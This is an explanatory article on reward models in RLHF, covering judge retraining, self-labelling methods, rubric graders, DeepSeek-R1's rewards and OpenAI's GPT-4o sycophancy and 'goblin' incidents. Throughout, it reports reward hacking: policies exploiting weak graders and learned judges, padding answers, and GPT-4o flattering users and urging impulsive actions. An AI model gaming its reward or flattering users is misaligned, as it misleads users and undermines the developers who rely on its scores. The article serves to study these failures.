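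Retraining the judge between rounds would still preserve most of the loop's savings. At Lee and colleagues' $0.67 per human comparison, retraining it three times with 1,000 new comparisons each time would cost about $2,000, against about $402,000 for having people label every pair in a run of Snorkel's size. But a larger judge or more varied prompts could require many more labels. Training would also have to pause between rounds while annotators label the new comparisons.

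### Refreshing the judge with old labels

Some methods update the judge without any new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original comparisons but change how much each one counts. If a small judge cannot be accurate everywhere, it should at least be accurate on the answers the policy now writes. The weight of a comparison is

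[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] · [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one three times as likely, the comparison counts six times as much.

They tested this on summarisation, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold model. The table gives win rates against reference summaries:

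| Policy | Frozen judge | Judge refreshed twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1B (three seeds) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The gains on a chat dataset were smaller, about three points. In a separate summarisation test, where GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

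Much of the improvement may come from changing the reference for the KL penalty rather than from retraining the preference model. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the preference model, they also made the current policy the new reference. In a single-seed test on Pythia-1B, changing the reference while keeping the original preference model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Also retraining the preference model once brought it to 68.6%, and retraining it twice brought it to 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns even a weight of e^−100 into about 0.90.

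These policies continued from one stage to the next without the failures that Wolf and colleagues saw. The KL coefficient was 500 times as large, which may have kept the policies from overoptimising badly before the preference model changed. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

This reweighting would be hard to apply to PairRM because it requires the probability of every training answer under the policy that wrote it, and PairRM's comparisons include answers by people and by many models.

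### Generating new labels automatically

Other methods create new comparisons by assuming which answer is better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) had the policy write ten answers to each prompt and grouped those with the same meaning. If one group was large enough, they treated its highest-scoring answer as better than an answer from outside the group. They retrained the preference model on these pairs and the original human comparisons, then restarted the policy's training from its supervised version.

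The win rate in human comparisons rose from 55.1% to 57.4% on 805 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. The most common answer is a reasonable guess for a factual question, but less obviously the best reply to a request for advice or a story.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume instead that each round improves the policy. After the first round, they paired the new policy's answer to each prompt with the old policy's answer and labelled the new one as better. They discarded a pair if the old preference model strongly preferred the old policy's answer. They then trained the preference model on the remaining pairs and on its own earlier rankings, and used it to rank the answers for the next round.

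They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter reward model from *RLHF Workflow*. The comparison methods did not update the judge:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mean length on AlpacaEval (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.1% | 20.6% | 1,899 |
| SPPO, three rounds | 46.4% | 33.6% | 2,128 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 47.2% | 34.7% | 1,930 |
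| Mutual-Taught, two rounds | 54.1% | 38.4% | 2,177 |

Mutual-Taught used only two-thirds of the prompts to train the policy and kept the rest for the preference model. Its answers were about 13% longer than those from iterative DPO, which may explain part of its lead, particularly on Arena-Hard.

The assumption behind the labels is circular. If the first round trained the policy to pad its answers, the new pairs would train the judge to prefer padding. The filter would probably miss this, because it relies on the judge that rewarded the padding. Even so, the judge seems to have improved on an outside benchmark. Its average RewardBench score rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two updates, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Its rankings also worked better for training a different policy. After one round of DPO on them, Mistral-7B scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval, compared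 with 42.0% using the original judge's rankings.

Shi and colleagues made further gains by repeating the whole procedure, but they restarted both models from their original versions to avoid overfitting. They warn that continuing the rounds indefinitely may lead to overoptimisation. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts.

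The judge's own labels appear to add little by themselves. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model's final layer on labels derived from its own scores improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning. When Shi and colleagues used only the judge's earlier rankings, without the comparisons between old and new policies, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval.

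### Adding penalties during training

A language model can also look for the reward model's errors while the policy trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method in which a large model reads 32 of the policy's answers every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes each one. A second model then checks every new answer against these descriptions, and each match lowers the answer's score by half a point.

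Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing. With the reward model alone, quality on outside benchmarks rose and then fell:

| Task and training signal | Best score | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
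| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found. This did not prevent reward hacking, and adding penalties still gave better results than the retrained model alone.

Dynalize needs no new human labels, but it loses the compute savings of a small judge. The model that checks the answers has 35 billion parameters, as does the policy, and it has to process about 100,000 answers over the 200 steps.

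## Learned preference rewards in production: DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o

DeepSeek and OpenAI have both described preference rewards going wrong in large production models, though neither company relied on a learned preference model alone. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on problems whose answers a program could check, and added preference rewards only near the end. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals at once. The model became noticeably flattering after an April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

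### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero's reward as having two equally weighted parts. The first checks whether the final answer matches an answer key or the code passes its tests, and the second checks whether the model has marked off its reasoning from its answer.

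DeepSeek says it did not use a learned reward model here because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take substantial computation and complicate the pipeline. Exploitation is a greater risk in a run this large, since each answer gives the policy another chance to find an error in a fixed preference model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, compared with about 300,000 in Snorkel's three rounds.

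R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only 24.7%. The rules also limited what it could practise. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

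### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

R1 itself went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards, including one for the share of words in the intended language.
3. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
4. A second run of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Preference rewards and general prompts entered only in the last 400.

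Two learned models supplied the rewards for general prompts. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to guard against the kind of length bias seen in Snorkel's run. The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts. Each response was labelled safe or unsafe, so the model is strictly a classifier rather than a preference model.

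The helpfulness model has R1's architecture with a scoring layer added, so it is presumably about as large as the policy. It scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. This may not fully protect the reasoning, since Baldo and colleagues found that habits rewarded in answers also spread to the policy's reasoning, even though their reward model never scored it.

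The training algorithm, GRPO, makes small scoring errors more important. It samples 16 answers to each prompt and turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes towards that answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If half the answers score 0.51 and half score 0.49, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and −1. This scaling largely removes the slow learning that Razin and colleagues attribute to low reward variance. But it also lets a tiny difference, which may only be noise, affect training as much as a large one. An answer key doesn't have this problem, because different rewards mean that one answer is right and another is wrong.

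If the last stage kept the earlier batch size, the 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers, including those to reasoning prompts. The main safeguard was to stop early, since the KL penalty probably restrained the model only weakly. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and in the first reinforcement learning run DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

### What DeepSeek saw in longer training

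DeepSeek reports that training for more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic errors in the reward model.

The graph resembles the overoptimisation curves from simulations with a gold reward model, but it measures performance on Codeforces, a programming test, and the helpfulness model trained only on prompts that don't require such reasoning. The policy could have become better at chat and worse at programming without exploiting any error in the reward model. Human ratings of the chat answers would help to show whether it did this or exploited such an error, but DeepSeek gives none for this run. It also doesn't identify the features that the reward model overrated.

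The shorter schedule did not cause a similar decline in the finished model:

| Test | Before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
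| SimpleQA in Chinese | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The preference rewards probably account for much of the improvement in chat. The earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. But the last stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards, and DeepSeek gives no scores for the model at that point.

The Arena-Hard result is also weakened because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's grading prompt, so the reward model learned to apply that benchmark's standard. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, is a more independent check. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in its ranking that corrects for style. However, the version of R1 from before the last training stage was not entered, so the ranking does not measure that stage's effect.

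### How GPT-4o became flattering

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI was concerned about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours.

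The GPT-4o update combined changes to memory, user feedback and the freshness of the training data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned these clicks into a reward, but a learned model probably predicted them, because reinforcement learning has to score new answers that no user has rated.

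OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account is more detailed, but it presents much of the causal explanation as a belief:

| Claim | Basis in OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward from users' clicks | Stated as fact |
| Most offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model | Results from before the launch |
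| Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Reports from before the launch |
| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check | Belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | Described as likely |
| Memory made the flattery worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the clicks remains unknown.

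An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes could combine. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the click-based reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. If w is the weight on clicks, the flattering answer's total lead is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

At w = 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. Suppose two changes would each raise w by 0.1. Either one alone would leave the candid answer ahead by 0.1, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training would then push the policy towards flattery.

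People who click to rate replies in their own conversations may also judge differently from hired annotators. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people reading single questions and answers chose the flattering version only about half the time. Users who have just received praise or agreement themselves have more reason to reward it, and a click records only their immediate reaction.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

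OpenAI's trial with users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Similar feedback had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to attract approval would tend to do well in the trial. The same problem arises when a GPT-4-class judge tests a PairRM-trained policy.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers noticed a change in tone and style but did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

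OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release, consider blocking launches over personality problems, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. He understood the GPT-4o update to be the first time OpenAI had used this data in an additional reward. In its first account, OpenAI described such clicks as a usual part of shaping its models, so it may have used them earlier in another way.

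### Goblins in later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more recent case with a clearer link to a particular reward, in which ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

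OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a learned preference model or from a language model following written instructions.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because supervised fine-tuning reused some of the model's own outputs. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy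 personality. So removing a faulty reward may not be enough if its effects remain in the data.

One mention of a goblin is harmless, so a judge that scores each answer separately is unlikely to penalize it. Employees and users noticed the repeated mentions across many conversations.

### Written rubrics as a reward

For tasks that a program cannot check, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model, called the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

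reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for not giving a specific drug dose. An answer that recommends urgent care and gives no dose but omits the warning signs scores 7/10, and developers can see why it lost points.

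A policy can still exploit the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the grades. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its grader, and measured how many all three checkers rejected. The table shows the medical results:

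| Grader during training | Agreement with the checkers' majority | New credits that all three rejected | HealthBench, an outside medical test |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | Reached 0.316 and was still rising |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in similar ways. The grader typically erred by giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, or by crediting a claim that the answer only implied. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also describes a strong dependence on grader quality as the drawback of using rubrics for open-ended tasks.

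Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem without the three expensive checkers. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the criteria. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the checkers' scores peaked, while the grader's own scores kept rising. An ordinary preference model has no written rubric to put in the prompt, so this test can't be applied to it directly.

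A stronger grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In the chest-pain example, an answer could score 10/10 and still contain several false statements, because no criterion covers them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding the presence of information were associated with longer answers that made more claims, although this evidence is only correlational.

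### What learned preferences still add

A rubric rewards only the qualities someone thought to write down. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models remain useful because people can often recognise a better answer without being able to list what makes it better, as in clinical counselling. They trained their reward model on preferences from clinical psychologists, and cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating model responses, even with a shared rubric.

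Learned preferences can also help write the rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on models that handle images, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled preference pair and checks whether they support the original choice. The resulting rewards are easier to inspect, but they still depend on the preference data and on a model that applies the rubrics.

A written rule works best against a fault that someone can describe. Developers could penalise empty praise, or check that a reply stays in the user's language by counting words, as DeepSeek did. Neither rule would help much in choosing between two honest condolence letters or two grammatically correct stories. For such choices, a learned preference model may be the best reward available, provided that people keep reading what the policy writes.

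### What developers used in 2026

Technical reports from Chinese developers show that three systems newer than R1 make more use of generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment instead of only outputting a score. These systems are Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| System | Tasks that a program can check | Open-ended tasks |
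|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Answer keys and tests | Learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, briefly |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Verifiable rewards | The model's own critiques, guided by rubrics |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Rules, as part of a mixed reward | Trained outcome reward models and generative ones |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Rules and test cases | The policy as a generative reward model, guided by rubrics |

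The GLM-5 team kept several kinds of reward because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but narrow, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but their scores vary more. The team also used human-written answers to guide the model's style.

With V4, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models that output a single score. The policy judges answers itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations. But a policy that grades its own work may overlook the faults it tends to produce, as in the earlier self-judging experiments. The human annotations and rubrics therefore matter more, because they are the parts of the reward that don't come from the policy.
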